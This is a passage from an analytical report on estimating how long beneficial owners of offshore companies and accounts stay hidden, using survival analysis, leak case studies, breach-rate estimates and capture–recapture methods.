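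The estimate also reflects the period before Mossack Fonseca's clients began to leave. They had been rapidly deactivating companies since 2009, according to ICIJ's *40 years of offshore companies opening and closing*.

Seven years is therefore a plausible average for the life of a company, but a poor estimate of how long an owner stays hidden. The leak covered about 214,000 entities, and no more than 82,000 of them were ever active at once. This means more than 60% were already inactive when the files leaked. The leak could still reveal their owners' names, so a study limited to active companies would miss many of the longest hidden periods.

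### The share still hidden after a given time

A single average cannot answer the question of how likely an owner is to be still hidden after ten years. Statisticians use a survival function for this. If *T* is the length of an owner's hidden period, then:

S(*t*) = probability that *T* is greater than *t*

If *S*(10) is 0.6, for example, 60% of owners are still hidden ten years after they started hiding. The risk of exposure changes with leaks, new laws and divorces, so it is better to estimate the curve from cases than to assume a constant yearly chance of exposure *h*, which would make *S*(*t*) equal to (1 − *h*)*ᵗ*.

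The main difficulty is that some cases have not ended. If an owner was still hidden when the analyst last checked, nine years after the start, the hidden period is at least nine years, but its full length is unknown. Statisticians call such a case right-censored. Leaving it out or counting it as exactly nine years would bias the result towards short periods.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses these cases for as long as the analyst can observe them. At each time *tᵢ* when at least one exposure happens, let *nᵢ* be the number of owners still hidden and under observation just before it, and *dᵢ* the number exposed at that time. The estimate is:

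Ŝ(*t*) = product of (1 − *dᵢ*/*nᵢ*) over every exposure time *tᵢ* up to and including *t*

Each factor is the share of the remaining owners who get past that point without exposure. Multiplying the factors gives the share who get past every point without exposure.

Suppose a researcher has access to a provider's files and wants to know how long eight owners stayed hidden from the public. Newspapers named five of them, after 3, 6, 6, 11 and 20 years. The other three were still hidden when the researcher last had information about them, after 4, 9 and 15 years.

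| Years since start | Hidden and under observation just before | Exposed | Share who stay hidden | Ŝ(*t*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 0.875 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 4/6 | 0.583 |
| 11 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.389 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Eight owners are under observation at the start. One is exposed at three years, leaving seven. Another drops out of observation at four years, so six are left when two are exposed at six years. Multiplying 7/8 by 4/6 gives 0.583. Another owner drops out at nine years, so three are left when one is exposed at 11 years.

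The median hidden period is the first time at which the estimate falls to half or below, here 11 years. Using only the five exposed owners would have given a median of six years. Including the three unfinished cases nearly doubles the median, even though nobody knows when they will end. The estimate's fall to zero at 20 years means little because only one owner was left by then.

*Investigating the concentration of High Yield Investment Programs in the United Kingdom* (2022) applies the same method to 450 online schemes that promised high returns, 49 of which were still running when data collection stopped. The median lifetime was 43 days, but the mean was 118 days because a minority lasted much longer. Nearly one in ten schemes survived for more than a year. Offshore secrecy lasts far longer, but hidden periods may well be just as skewed, in which case the mean would overstate the typical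 one.

The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that owners who drop out of observation face the same later risk as those who remain. This would be false if, for example, the most cautious owners were the ones who moved their records elsewhere. In offshore leaks, a newspaper may also name hundreds of one provider's clients on the same day, so their hidden periods differ only by when each of them started. As with breach rates, margins of error that treat the owners as independent would be much too narrow. The choice of owners in the sample can also distort the curve, and the method does not correct for people who never appear in the data.

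### Blairmore Holdings and Eduard Seidel's accounts

Ian Cameron, a stockbroker and the father of the British prime minister David Cameron, helped set up the investment fund Blairmore Holdings in Panama in 1982. OCCRP's *Reforming the Secret World* reports that he controlled it from then until his death in 2010. ICIJ's *Ian Cameron* notes that he did not appear as a director until 1989, though a 2006 prospectus described him as instrumental in forming the fund. Until 2006, Blairmore used many bearer shares, which made its investors hard to identify.

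The Guardian wrote about Ian Cameron and the Blairmore fund in April 2012, four years before the Panama Papers. His connection to the fund is often treated as a discovery of that leak, which would wrongly imply that it stayed hidden for 34 years. Tax Justice Network's *UK Cameron family* (2012) quotes the Guardian article at length. The Independent's *Cameron's father 'used tax havens to build family fortune'* repeated the story and added that there was no suggestion he had acted illegally. In April 2016, Fortune's *The Panama Papers Have Britain's Leaders Tied in Knots* (2016) acknowledged that some of the information had already been available.

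The public could therefore link Ian Cameron to Blairmore after 30 years, or after 23 counting from when he became a director. Investors who read the 2006 prospectus could have made the link earlier. It is debatable whether the case belongs in a study of hidden owners, because he ran a fund in which other people invested, which is not the same as owning the fund's assets.

David Cameron's own stake is easier to classify. He and his wife held shares in Blairmore from 1997 until January 2010, when they sold them for more than $50,000. He disclosed this in a television interview on 7 April 2016, 19 years after they acquired the shares and six years after they sold them. A search in 2016 for the fund's current owners would have missed them.

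Eduard Seidel's ownership was much harder to find, even after he became the subject of a criminal case. Seidel ran the communications business in Nigeria for Siemens, the German engineering company, and used cash and luxury watches to win contracts. OCCRP's *Bribing Businessman Had Secret Credit Suisse Accounts* (2022) lists six accounts that he opened at Credit Suisse or its subsidiary between 1985 and 2005. The largest, opened in 1989, held more than 54.5 million Swiss francs at its peak, while his salary was about €300,000 a year.

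In November 2006 police raided Siemens's headquarters. Three of Seidel's accounts closed that year, at least two of them in the month after the raid. A year later, his name appeared in a database that banks use to check customers. A German court gave him a one-year suspended sentence for bribing foreign officials, and he told prosecutors in 2008 that he had not illegally enriched himself. His largest account stayed active until at least 2016, almost a decade after his conviction.

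German prosecutors told reporters that they had not known about any of the accounts. The public learned of them in February 2022, 33 years after Seidel opened the largest one. It is not known when someone copied the bank's data, but the data include activity from 2016, so the copying happened at least about 27 years after he opened that account. Seidel denies that he stole from Siemens or received money from corruption in Nigeria.

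Seidel's conviction did not expose the account, so the account should still count as hidden after that date. If an owner has six accounts, the hidden period should be measured separately for each, because an investigator may find one and miss the others. Credit Suisse would not comment on individual clients, but a Swiss compliance specialist told reporters that its staff should have noticed the account. The bank had the record that linked Seidel to the money, and it had good reason to check that record for at least ten years after the raid on Siemens.

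The table shows how the choice of clock affects these cases.

| Case | Start | End | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wintris | Purchase, December 2007 | Tax investigators buy the data, 2015 | 7–8 years |
| Wintris | Purchase, December 2007 | Public disclosure, March 2016 | 8 years |
| Falson, Benediktsson's share | Incorporation, 2005 | Press report on the Dubai property, 2010 | 5 years |
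| Falson, Benediktsson's share | Incorporation, 2005 | Public reports on the company, 2016 | 11 years |
| Blairmore, Ian Cameron's role | Formation, 1982 | Guardian article, April 2012 | 30 years |
| Blairmore, Ian Cameron's role | First directorship, 1989 | Guardian article, April 2012 | 23 years |
| Blairmore, David Cameron's shares | Purchase, 1997 | Television interview, April 2016 | 19 years |
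| Seidel's largest account | Opening, 1989 | Suisse Secrets, February 2022 | 33 years |

An average of the last column would be misleading because reporters chose these people for being politicians, relatives of politicians or convicted of bribery, and the same case can appear twice. But the table does show that offshore secrecy doesn't typically end within a few years of a company's creation. Some owners stay hidden for decades without any sign that they did anything unusual to protect their records.

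### Hidden or merely private

A tax authority may know about an owner whom the public cannot identify. In *PM Commons statement on Panama Papers*, Cameron (2016) said that Blairmore had registered with the British tax authority from the beginning and filed a return every year, and that the Financial Times listed its share price. If so, the fund was never hidden from the tax authority, although the public did not know who all its investors were. Gunnlaugsson and Benediktsson likewise said they had declared their companies.

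Such assets are better described as private than hidden. Most people's bank accounts are also private, since the tax office can look up the balance but neighbours cannot. An estimate of how long someone can hide assets from the authorities should count the 2007 Wintris purchase as an eight-year hidden period only if the couple's account of their tax returns is wrong. Tax returns are confidential, so outsiders usually have only the owner's word.

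In *Tax Evasion and Inequality*, Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman (2019) checked a whole group of owners against official records. They worked with the tax administrations of Norway, Sweden and Denmark, which had received the HSBC files that Falciani took. The files covered 30,412 clients with about 112,000 accounts. Swiss prosecutors counted 120,000 clients, perhaps because they included other people connected to the accounts.

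The tax administrations picked out every account with a possible link to Scandinavia, such as an owner or attorney with a Scandinavian address or nationality. They were able to match about 90% of these accounts to tax records because HSBC had recorded the beneficial owner's name even when a shell company held the money. Some of the unmatched accounts may have belonged to banks or charities, and others to companies whose owners HSBC had not recorded.

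Tax officials in Norway and Denmark then investigated whether the owners had reported the income from their accounts, and found that 90–95% had not. US Senate inquiries found similar rates, 85–95%, among American-owned accounts at UBS and Credit Suisse in 2007–2008.

The HSBC figure is strong evidence because Falciani took the records of the whole bank. The data therefore included both people who had declared their accounts and people who had not, and officials did not choose whom to investigate by looking for suspicious returns. The bank's customers also seem to have been fairly typical. Across 134 countries, each country's share of the wealth at HSBC closely followed its share of foreign wealth in all Swiss banks.

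To study who the evaders were, Alstadsæter and colleagues excluded people who said they lived outside Scandinavia, combined members of the same household, and removed Norwegians who had declared their accounts. They could not remove the 20 to 30 declared accounts in Denmark and Sweden. This left 520 households. The richest 0.01% of households were 13 times more likely to be among them than households in the lower half of the richest 1%.

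The economists classified accounts by whether they appeared on a tax return, not by whether a court convicted their owners. Denmark's tax authority had to drop many cases because a leaked file was not enough to prove ownership in court and neither the taxpayer nor the Swiss authorities would help. Counting only convictions would have made many undeclared accounts look private but legal. It would also have skewed the sample towards the largest accounts, because tax officials had reason to focus on those.

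The match measured how many owners were hidden from the tax office in about 2006, not how long they had been hidden, but it does help in measuring that duration. If 5–10% of HSBC's clients had declared their accounts, an analyst should leave them out of a study of concealment from the tax office, or start its survival curve at 0.90–0.95 instead of 1. A study of concealment from the public would still include them, since a declared account is no easier for a reporter to find.

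The same correction is not possible for the Panama Papers. The economists matched 165 Norwegian and Swedish households to Mossack Fonseca's companies but did not know how many had evaded tax, because official investigations were still under way. The HSBC rate may be too high for Mossack Fonseca's clients, because a company can have lawful uses that an undeclared bank account does not. Without a similar match to tax records, the incorporation dates in the database can help show how long owners stayed hidden from the public, but not from the tax office.

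## Correcting for cases that the leaks do not show

A survival curve describes only the owners in the data. The data omit owners whose provider's files never leaked and owners who never used a provider. Nobody knows how many owners are missing, but researchers can often tell whether leaving them out makes a figure too high or too low.

### Providers that never leaked

Suppose 100 providers open on the same day and each has a 1% chance per year of having its files leaked. The average time before a provider's files leak is 100 years. After 30 years, about 26 providers will have had leaks, on average about 14 years after opening. An analyst who studied only those 26 would conclude that secrecy lasts about 14 years, leaving out the 74 or so providers whose clients are still hidden. Studying only leaked providers makes hidden periods look too short, and the error is largest when leaks are rare.

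The firms that leaked may also differ from other firms. Villamil, Kertész and Wachs (2022), in *Computational Approaches to the Study of Corruption*, note that offshore leaks often come from a few large firms. Much of the research depends on these same firms. Alstadsæter, Collin and Økland (2025), in *Safely Opening Pandora's Box*, found around forty papers over twenty years that used leaked or illicit data, and roughly half relied only on ICIJ's Offshore Leaks Database.

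Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Spillover Effects of Offshore Leaks* (2024) treats leaked companies as not systematically different from similar companies whose documents stayed private. In *Corruption, Shell Companies and Financial Secrecy*, Haberly, Shipley and Barrington (2023) summarise a study of 36,000 company formations in ICIJ's data, but warn that the data may or may not be representative.

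The optimistic view has some support. According to an early report on that project from GI ACE, the anti-corruption research programme that funded it, the Panama and Paradise data usually gave similar results when the team analysed them separately. But this compares one set of leaked records with another, so it cannot show whether the firms that leaked had ordinary security. If poorly protected firms tend to leak first, the remaining firms will be breached less often than past leaks suggest, and their clients will stay hidden for longer.

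A single firm's files can also distort the picture of where hidden ownership is concentrated. In *The political economy of big data leaks*, Sacco, Arenas and De Domenico (2022) used data mostly from Mossack Fonseca to map what they call the skeleton of tax evasion worldwide, with the British Virgin Islands (BVI) in the largest role. Mossack Fonseca sold a great many BVI companies, so its files would have put the BVI near the centre even if hidden ownership were concentrated elsewhere. The BVI's prominence is probably real, because GI ACE judges that it is likely to have more shell companies than anywhere except Delaware. The ranking of smaller jurisdictions is less reliable.

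### Owners with no provider file

Some hidden owners never deal with an offshore provider, for instance because a relative or a local company holds the property. Villamil and colleagues describe a Mexican scandal in which hundreds of domestic shell companies won contracts for public projects they never delivered. Researchers traced the network through official records and found that all the companies were connected when they counted legal representatives and administrators as well as owners. People can also own foreign property directly. The 2025 guide by Alstadsæter and colleagues describes leaked data on individual owners of property in Dubai, whom a search of provider files could miss.

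Leaving out owners who use no provider overstates the share of all hidden owners whom provider leaks can expose. The effect on the average time ownership stays hidden is less certain. Without a provider, one fewer party holds records of the arrangement, but the owner often depends on a relative or associate who may later fall out with them or have to testify. Villamil and colleagues think it likely that more effective corruption rings go undetected for longer, which would make the known cases shorter on average than all cases.

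### Famous owners

ICIJ's *Offshore Trove Exposes Trump-Russia links and Piggy Banks*, its main story on the Paradise Papers, drew on 13.4 million records. It led with Donald Trump's commerce secretary, Justin Trudeau's chief fundraiser, the queen of England and more than 120 politicians. Such people are a very small part of the files. When GI ACE mapped every company that ICIJ had linked to a politically exposed person in the Offshore Leaks, Panama and Paradise data, it found just under 300 companies and 140 people. Reporters still have good reasons to start with prominent people, and the World Bank notes that leaks often lead to investigations of politicians.

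News coverage overstates the chance that a leak will publicly expose an ordinary client. It can also make hidden periods look longer or shorter than they usually are. An account that stayed secret for 33 years makes a better story than one that stayed secret for four, so published cases may overstate the typical period. But journalists and rivals start looking into politicians early in their careers, which could have the opposite effect. Researchers with access to a full leak can correct for these biases by drawing owners at random from the whole client list.

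### Long-lived companies

A company that exists for 20 years is more likely to be active on any particular day than one that exists for two. To see how much this matters, suppose a provider creates 200 companies every year. Half last 2 years and half last 20, so the average lifetime of a new company is 11 years. Once the business has been running for a while, 200 short-lived companies and 2,000 long-lived ones are active on any given day. The average lifetime of those 2,200 companies is:

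(200 × 2 + 2,000 × 20) / 2,200 ≈ 18 years

The long-lived companies make up half of those created but ten-elevenths of those active. A list of active companies, such as a registry snapshot, would therefore overstate the average lifetime by about seven years. The list also shows only how long each company has existed so far, which on average is half its eventual lifetime, or about nine years in this example. An analyst who took nine years as the full lifetime would come fairly close to the true average of 11, but only because the two errors partly cancel out.

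A full archive avoids the bias because it includes records of companies that have closed. Mossack Fonseca's files seem close to a full archive, since most of the entities in them were already inactive. Deleting old files brings some of the bias back. If the provider in the example kept each file for five years after the company closed, the average lifetime of the companies on file would be about 16 years. Investigators need to know how long a provider kept its records before using them to measure how long companies last.

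### What the length of discovered cases can show

Economists who study cartels, groups of firms that secretly fix prices, have a similar problem, because they know the duration only of cartels that someone discovered. Some expected the hidden cartels to last longer than the known ones, and others expected them to be shorter. Harrington and Wei, in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, show that either can be true. In their model a cartel can end each year because it collapses, with probability λ, or because the authorities discover it, with probability ρ. Its average duration is:

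1 / (λ + ρ − λρ)

If every cartel has the same chance of collapse and the same chance of discovery, the discovered cartels last as long on average as the others. If cartels differ only in how easy they are to discover, the sample of discovered cartels contains too many easily discovered ones, which are short-lived. If they differ only in stability, it contains too many stable ones, which are long-lived. In most of Harrington and Wei's simulations the error was under 20%, but it reached about 34% when the chance of collapse was high and varied a lot while the chance of discovery was low.

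Hidden ownership, like a cartel, can end through exposure, but an owner may also close the company or sell the asset before anyone finds out. Owners probably differ in how likely each ending is, so the direction of the error is uncertain. In the model, a cartel that collapses before it is discovered is never caught, whereas a leaked archive can expose an owner years after the company closed. A full archive is therefore more representative than a list of cartel convictions.

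Durations cannot show how many cases escape discovery. Suppose 10% of cartels collapse each year and the authorities discover 5%. The average duration is 6.9 years, and it is the same if 5% collapse and the authorities discover 10%. But if a cartel that has just collapsed is as easy to discover as an active one, about 66% escape discovery in the first example and 31% in the second. Similarly, even a precise average of how long exposed owners stayed hidden would not show how many owners are never exposed.

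### Estimating a breach rate

To estimate how many record holders lose their files, an analyst can divide the number of breaches by the number of provider-years. One provider that operates for one year contributes one provider-year:

breach rate = number of breaches / total provider-years

The breach rate is hard to estimate because nobody seems to have published a worldwide count of licensed offshore providers. As an illustration, if 30 breaches happened in 15 years among 1,500 providers, the rate would be 0.13% a year (30 breaches in 22,500 provider-years). If there were only 150 providers, it would be 1.3%. After 20 years at those rates, 97% or 77% of providers, respectively, would still not have been breached.

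Two partial counts allow a rough check. Six Pandora providers had worked as BVI registered agents, compared with at least 101 firms that did so in 2021. North Rhine-Westphalia had ten Swiss datasets, while more than 200 banks were operating in Switzerland in 2007, according to Alstadsæter and colleagues.

| Basis | Breaches | Record-holder years | Rate per year | No breach after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
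| Illustration with 1,500 providers | 30 | 22,500 | 0.13% | 97% |
| Illustration with 150 providers | 30 | 2,250 | 1.3% | 77% |
| BVI agents, Pandora leak only, over an assumed 15 years | 6 | About 1,500 | 0.4% | 92% |
| Swiss banks, purchases in 2010–2014 | 10 | About 1,000 | 1% | 82% |

Neither partial count gives a dependable rate. The BVI figure leaves out other leaks, such as Commonwealth Trust's, and it would double if the right period were seven and a half years. The Swiss figure comes from years when a German state was paying well for data. It also treats each purchase as one breach, though a purchase could involve several banks. Still, both fall inside the illustrative range, so a rate between 0.4% and 1% a year is a more reasonable starting point than either extreme.

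The tenfold uncertainty about the denominator, the number of providers, matters more than random variation in the number of breaches. The margin of error from that variation would be about 18% either way if the 30 breaches were independent, and about 45% if they came from only five separate sources.

The number of breaches is also uncertain. Distributed Denial of Secrets, the group that worked on the Cypriot files, hosts more than 350 leaks, but these include leaks from organizations that don't know who owns offshore assets. A count of famous leaks, on the other hand, would omit data that tax authorities bought without announcing it.

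A breach rate borrowed from Swiss banks could mislead if applied to a small provider in a country whose tax authority has never bought data. Peru's competition commission took a similar risk when it set fines for cartels. *Probability of cartel detection* (2026) reports that the commission's assumed detection probabilities had no apparent empirical basis apart from references to foreign studies. If such a probability is too high, the fines are too low to deter cartels.

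These rates are for a single record holder. With three unconnected holders, the chance that none loses its files in 20 years is about 92% at the lower illustrative rate and 46% at the higher one.

### Counting clients instead of firms

A breach rate for firms gives every firm the same weight, although one firm may have 50 times as many clients as another. Suppose 10 large providers have 5,000 clients each and 90 small ones have 100 each. A leak from any one provider counts as 1% of firms, but it affects 8.5% of clients if the provider is large and 0.17% if it is small. To estimate the risk to a typical owner, an analyst should therefore divide the number of clients whose files leaked by the total number of client-years.

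HSBC's private bank was one of more than 200 Swiss banks, or less than 0.5% of them, but Alstadsæter and colleagues report that it managed $118.4 billion, 4.4% of all foreign wealth in Swiss banks. Its breach therefore counts about nine times as much when banks are weighted by wealth as when they are weighted equally.

Weighting probably raises the estimated risk to owners overall, because the known leaks include many large firms. Large firms have more staff who could copy files, and their files are more attractive to thieves and reporters. But a leak from a small firm is less likely to make the news, so the gap in risk between large and small firms may be smaller than it appears.

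Weighting by wealth is less stable than weighting by the number of clients, because a single account can hold a large share of the total. One HSBC account, in the name of Venezuela's national treasurer, held $11.9 billion, a tenth of the bank's total. The Panama and Paradise data cannot be weighted by wealth, because the public records do not include the value of what the companies owned.

### Capture–recapture

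Ecologists estimate the number of animals in a lake or forest by catching some, marking them, releasing them and catching a second sample. The more marked animals there are in the second sample, the smaller the population must be. If *n*₁ is the size of the first sample, *n*₂ the size of the second and *m* the number of animals in both, the estimated population is:

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

Two leaks could serve as the samples for estimating the number of offshore owners. Suppose one leak names 10,000 owners, another names 8,000, and 200 people appear in both. The first leak then names 2.5% of the owners in the second. If it also names 2.5% of all offshore owners, there are 400,000 in total.

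The method assumes that the population did not change between the samples, that every owner was equally likely to be in a leak, and that being in one leak did not affect the chance of being in another. It also requires accurate matching, because treating two people with the same name as one would overstate the overlap and underestimate the population.

Offshore leaks break most of these assumptions. The five in ICIJ's database, the obvious candidates, became public over eight years, during which owners opened and closed many companies. Most clients may need only one provider, which would make the overlap between leaks too small. If the overlap were half what chance would produce, the estimate would be double the true number. After the Mossack Fonseca leak, many of the firm's clients moved to providers in the Pandora Papers, which can make the overlap too large. The Bahamas registry also lists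 companies that some of the providers created, so it is not an independent sample. These errors push the estimate in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, used a version of the method that allows the population to change. He treated each firm that the European Commission caught in a cartel as a marked animal and recorded whether it was caught again in later years. Let φ be the chance that a firm survives to the next year and *p* the chance that the Commission catches it in a given year. If both are constant, the chance that a firm caught in year 1 is missed in year 2, caught in year 3 and missed in year 4 is:

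φ(1 − *p*) × φ*p* × [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − *p*)]

The part in square brackets allows for both reasons the firm might not be seen in year 4, that it had gone or that the Commission missed it. Ormosi's method finds the values of φ and *p* that best fit the histories of all the firms. He later released data on 588 firms in 26 yearly samples. He concluded that the authorities discover less than a fifth of cartels. He considers this an upper bound because uncaught firms are presumably no easier to catch than the ones in his data.

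This version would suit offshore owners better, but it needs many people to be caught more than once. It must also allow for what ecologists call trap response, a change in an animal's behaviour after its first capture. An owner named in one leak may declare everything or move, and either would change their chance of appearing in the next. A fairer test would compare complete client lists from two banks for the same year, both copied before any publicity. A tax authority that has bought several lists could do this, since it has the full names and dates of birth needed for accurate matching.

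### Arthur Andersen's former clients

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much fraud goes undetected by studying a group of companies that suddenly came under close scrutiny. The audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the scandal at its client Enron in late 2001. About a fifth of large American public companies had used Andersen that year, and all of them had to find new auditors while investors and reporters looked for similar scandals. The paper counts frauds that started before the end of November 2001 and came to light afterwards.

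They assumed that Andersen's clients had been no more fraudulent than other companies, and that the extra scrutiny uncovered every fraud among them. The share of fraud detected in normal conditions is then a simple ratio:

detection rate = share of other companies caught / share of former Andersen clients caught

Dyck told the University of Toronto that three times as much fraud was detected among the former Andersen clients. The best estimate of the detection rate was 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. Estimates ranged from 0.29 for fraud that auditors found to 0.52 for cases in which the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, acted over a company's accounts.

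The assumption that Andersen's clients were similar to other companies has good support. On eight measures of fraud or fraud risk, they looked no worse between 1998 and 2000. The assumption that the new auditors detected every fraud is much less plausible, especially since about a quarter of the clients kept the same partner in charge of the audit after the switch. If the new auditors missed some frauds, the true detection rate is lower than Dyck and colleagues' estimate of 0.33. It is also lower if Enron made everyone more alert, because that would have raised the number of frauds found at the other companies.

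A provider leak resembles Andersen's collapse because it exposes a whole group of clients to scrutiny for reasons that have little to do with most of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tax authority identified 40% of the undeclared owners at a leaked provider over five years, but only 2% of similar owners elsewhere. The same ratio would put the normal detection rate at no more than 5% over five years. This comparison is hard to make in practice because nobody outside an unleaked provider has a list of its clients, whereas Dyck and colleagues had a full list of public companies.

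A later leak could supply that list. Many of the Pandora providers' clients were already with them in 2016, when Mossack Fonseca's files became public but the Pandora providers' files did not. A tax authority with both sets of names could check how many people in each group it had identified by September 2021, just before the Pandora Papers came out. It would have to leave out clients who had moved from Mossack Fonseca, and compare people from the same country with similar companies. *Spillover Effects of Offshore Leaks* suggests that a leak may also affect companies in the same jurisdiction whose records stayed private. If the 2016 leak made tax officials look harder at those companies, the estimate would again be too high, so it would still work as an upper bound.

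### How fast secrets leak from the people who know them

The physicist David Robert Grimes started from the number of people who know a secret. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, assumed that each of *N* people has the same small chance *p* per year of revealing it, by accident or on purpose, and that one such leak is enough to expose everything. The yearly rate of failure is φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᴺ*, where φ now has a different meaning from Ormosi's. If *N* stays constant, the chance of exposure within *t* years is:

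*L*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−φ*t*)

He estimated *p* from three exposed secrets: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study that left men with syphilis untreated, and a scandal over unreliable forensic tests at the FBI. For each, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the secret came out. PRISM involved up to 30,000 people and lasted six years, which gave an estimate of about 4 in a million per person per year. The FBI case involved 500 people and also lasted six years, which gave about 245 in a million, 60 times as high.

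The original formula was wrong when the number of people changed. It multiplied the current rate by the whole time elapsed, so as the people who knew a secret died, the chance that it had already come out appeared to fall. In one example the chance peaked at 38% after 29 years and then declined, which is impossible for a cumulative probability. Grimes's published correction (2016) adds up the rate over time instead:

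*L*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−∫φ(*s*)d*s*), with the integral running from 0 to *t*

The corrected chance can only rise. Grimes's main conclusions did not change because they assumed a constant number of people.

Suppose 100 of a provider's employees can open the client files. Under the model, the chance of a leak at Grimes's lowest value of *p* is 0.04% a year and 0.8% over 20 years. At his highest, it is 2.4% a year and 38% over 20 years. This range is wider than the one from the invented provider counts, so the model does little to narrow the estimate of the breach rate.

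The inputs to Grimes's model are also a poor match for offshore files. He estimated *p* from three government secrets that had all come out, which tends to make it too high, as he acknowledges. He argues that his generous counts of the people involved more than make up for this, but he had no sample of lasting secrets to check against. The model also leaves out outsiders, so it doesn't cover an intrusion like the one Appleby described. It assumes that any leak ends the secret, but Falciani at first found no buyer for HSBC's client data. The model is useful for showing that the risk grows with the number of people who have access, but even a rough count of breaches at banks and providers is better evidence of the rate than three government scandals.

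## Owners who stayed unidentified after their records leaked

A leak exposes an owner only if the owner's name is in the files, and it was often missing from Mossack Fonseca's. When the firm discovered in March 2016 that someone had copied its records, its staff began asking banks, lawyers and accountants who owned the companies it had set up. Two months later they still could not name the owners of more than 70% of its 28,500 active companies in the British Virgin Islands or 75% of its 10,500 in Panama, according to OCCRP's *Inside the Fall of Mossack Fonseca* (2018). Together, that is about 28,000 of 39,000 companies.

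The gap in the original leak was probably wider, because those files end in 2015, before the search began. The Guardian's *The transfer of wealth* (2016) describes a sample of about 13,000 real owners that Mossack Fonseca had recently compiled, while the newspaper's data covered more than 200,000 companies. The 13,000 would have needed to own an average of about 15 companies each to account for them all.

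### Why the firm did not know

Mossack Fonseca rarely dealt with the owners of its shell companies. *After the Media Circus, What (If Anything) Have We Learned* (Sharman, 2016) describes the firm as one of a handful of wholesalers that sold shell companies to intermediaries, who resold them to the owners. It dealt with 14,000 intermediaries, while other wholesalers of its size had 2,000–3,000. Banks alone set up nearly 15,600 companies through the firm (ICIJ, 2016).

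The firm's lawyer, Guillermina McDonald, said in 2018 that its clients were the lawyers, bankers and accountants, not the people who used the companies, which explains the missing names. She also said the firm "always" knew what it had to know about owners, but its own emails cast doubt on that. In 2016 the Seychelles regulator asked who owned some of the 5,379 active companies the firm had incorporated there. A senior director, Josette Roquebert, wrote to colleagues that relying on certain third parties to vouch for owners "could be considered a breach" of Seychelles law. An audit later found that the local office had violated six anti-money-laundering laws and regulations.

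The intermediaries often did know who the owners were. Sharman cites a Guardian report that the BVI's financial intelligence unit made 90 requests to Mossack Fonseca in 2015 and obtained the names of 89 beneficial owners. A year later, the firm could not name 70% of the owners of its BVI companies. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the firm got the names from intermediaries each time the authorities asked. The 90 requests may also have concerned companies with better records than most, and the count does not show whether the names were correct.

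Even so, an owner who is missing from a provider's files may still be traceable. The files usually name the intermediary, and a government can require the intermediary to identify the owner. Reporters don't have that power, so a tax office may identify more owners from the same leak than a newspaper can.

Some intermediaries had lost touch with the owners. Nicole Didi, a Swiss adviser who acted for 80 of Mossack Fonseca's companies, wrote in March 2017 that a client had disappeared and she could not find him. Records that a provider compiles after a leak also need checking. ICIJ reports that Mossack Fonseca suggested that an accountant in Uruguay write and backdate a document so that the firm would appear to have had accurate ownership information about one company from the start, but the accountant refused.

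### Missing, false and buried names

Some companies issued bearer shares, so they had no named shareholder to record. When the BVI cracked down on these shares in 2005, Mossack Fonseca moved that business to Panama. But according to Sharman, the number of Panamanian companies with bearer shares had fallen from 6,000 to about 100 by 2015, because of regulation and banks' growing reluctance to hold accounts for them. Bearer shares therefore explain gaps in old records much better than gaps in recent ones.

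A false name hides an owner better than a blank field because it gives an investigator no reason to keep looking. ICIJ's *Panamanian Law Firm Is Gatekeeper To Vast Flow of Murky Offshore Secrets* (2016) describes a New York author of financial advice who hid $1 million from the IRS in an account at HSBC in Guernsey. A man who worked for Mossack Fonseca posed as the account's owner. The firm denied that it provided such services to deceive banks. Some of the firm's Panamanian foundations initially listed a charity, such as the World Wildlife Fund, as the beneficiary. Anyone who measures a leak by its completed owner fields will count such stand-ins and charities as identified owners.

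Mistakes can also link people to offshore companies they don't own. Jean-Yves de Louvigny, a banker whose name appeared in the Panama Papers, told Mossack Fonseca that he had never had anything to do with an offshore company and demanded that it delete his name from its files.

Other names appear in the leak, but outside the fields that a database can easily use. In March 2005, Costa Rican Olympic officials asked Mossack Fonseca to help them get clear title to a property that the Mexican government had confiscated from Rafael Caro Quintero, the former head of a drug cartel. An offshore company still owned the property on paper. The shareholder section of the company's file contained only "No data found!", but a lawyer working for Mossack Fonseca wrote in an internal email that Caro Quintero appeared to be the real owner. A search of the shareholder records would have missed him. The number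 of unidentified owners in a leak therefore depends partly on how much of it has been read, and can keep falling for years after publication.

The unidentified owners are unlikely to be a random sample. Chang, Harrington and Rockmore (*Secrecy strategies*, 2025) compared clients from 65 countries in ICIJ's data. Where the risk of government confiscation was high, because of weak civil rights or very effective law enforcement, clients tended to choose advisers who made heavy use of nominees and bearer instruments. The study measured this use across each adviser's whole clientele, so it can't show that a particular client used a nominee. But it suggests that people with the most to fear from their own governments are underrepresented among identified owners.

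### Providers that recorded more owners

Other record holders kept better files. HSBC's Swiss private bank had recorded enough owners for Scandinavian tax officials to match about 90% of the relevant accounts. Finance Uncovered's *Seychelles secrets* reports on more than a hundred British firms fronted by nominees linked to Alpha Consulting, a Seychelles provider. Reporters used Pandora Papers documents to identify the hidden owners of many of these firms.

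Bingham (2026), in *When Concealed Links Cannot Be Recovered*, counts the links in ICIJ's Offshore Leaks Database that connect an entity to someone labelled "beneficial owner" or something similar. The table compares these counts with the approximate number of entities ICIJ published from each leak.

| Leak | Ownership links | Entities published | Links per 100 entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore Leaks | 5,823 | 100,000 | 6 |
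| Panama Papers | 15,245 | 214,000 | 7 |
| Bahamas Leaks | 0 | 175,000 | 0 |
| Paradise Papers | 25,981 | 270,000 | 10 |
| Pandora Papers | 37,123 | 26,000 | 140 |

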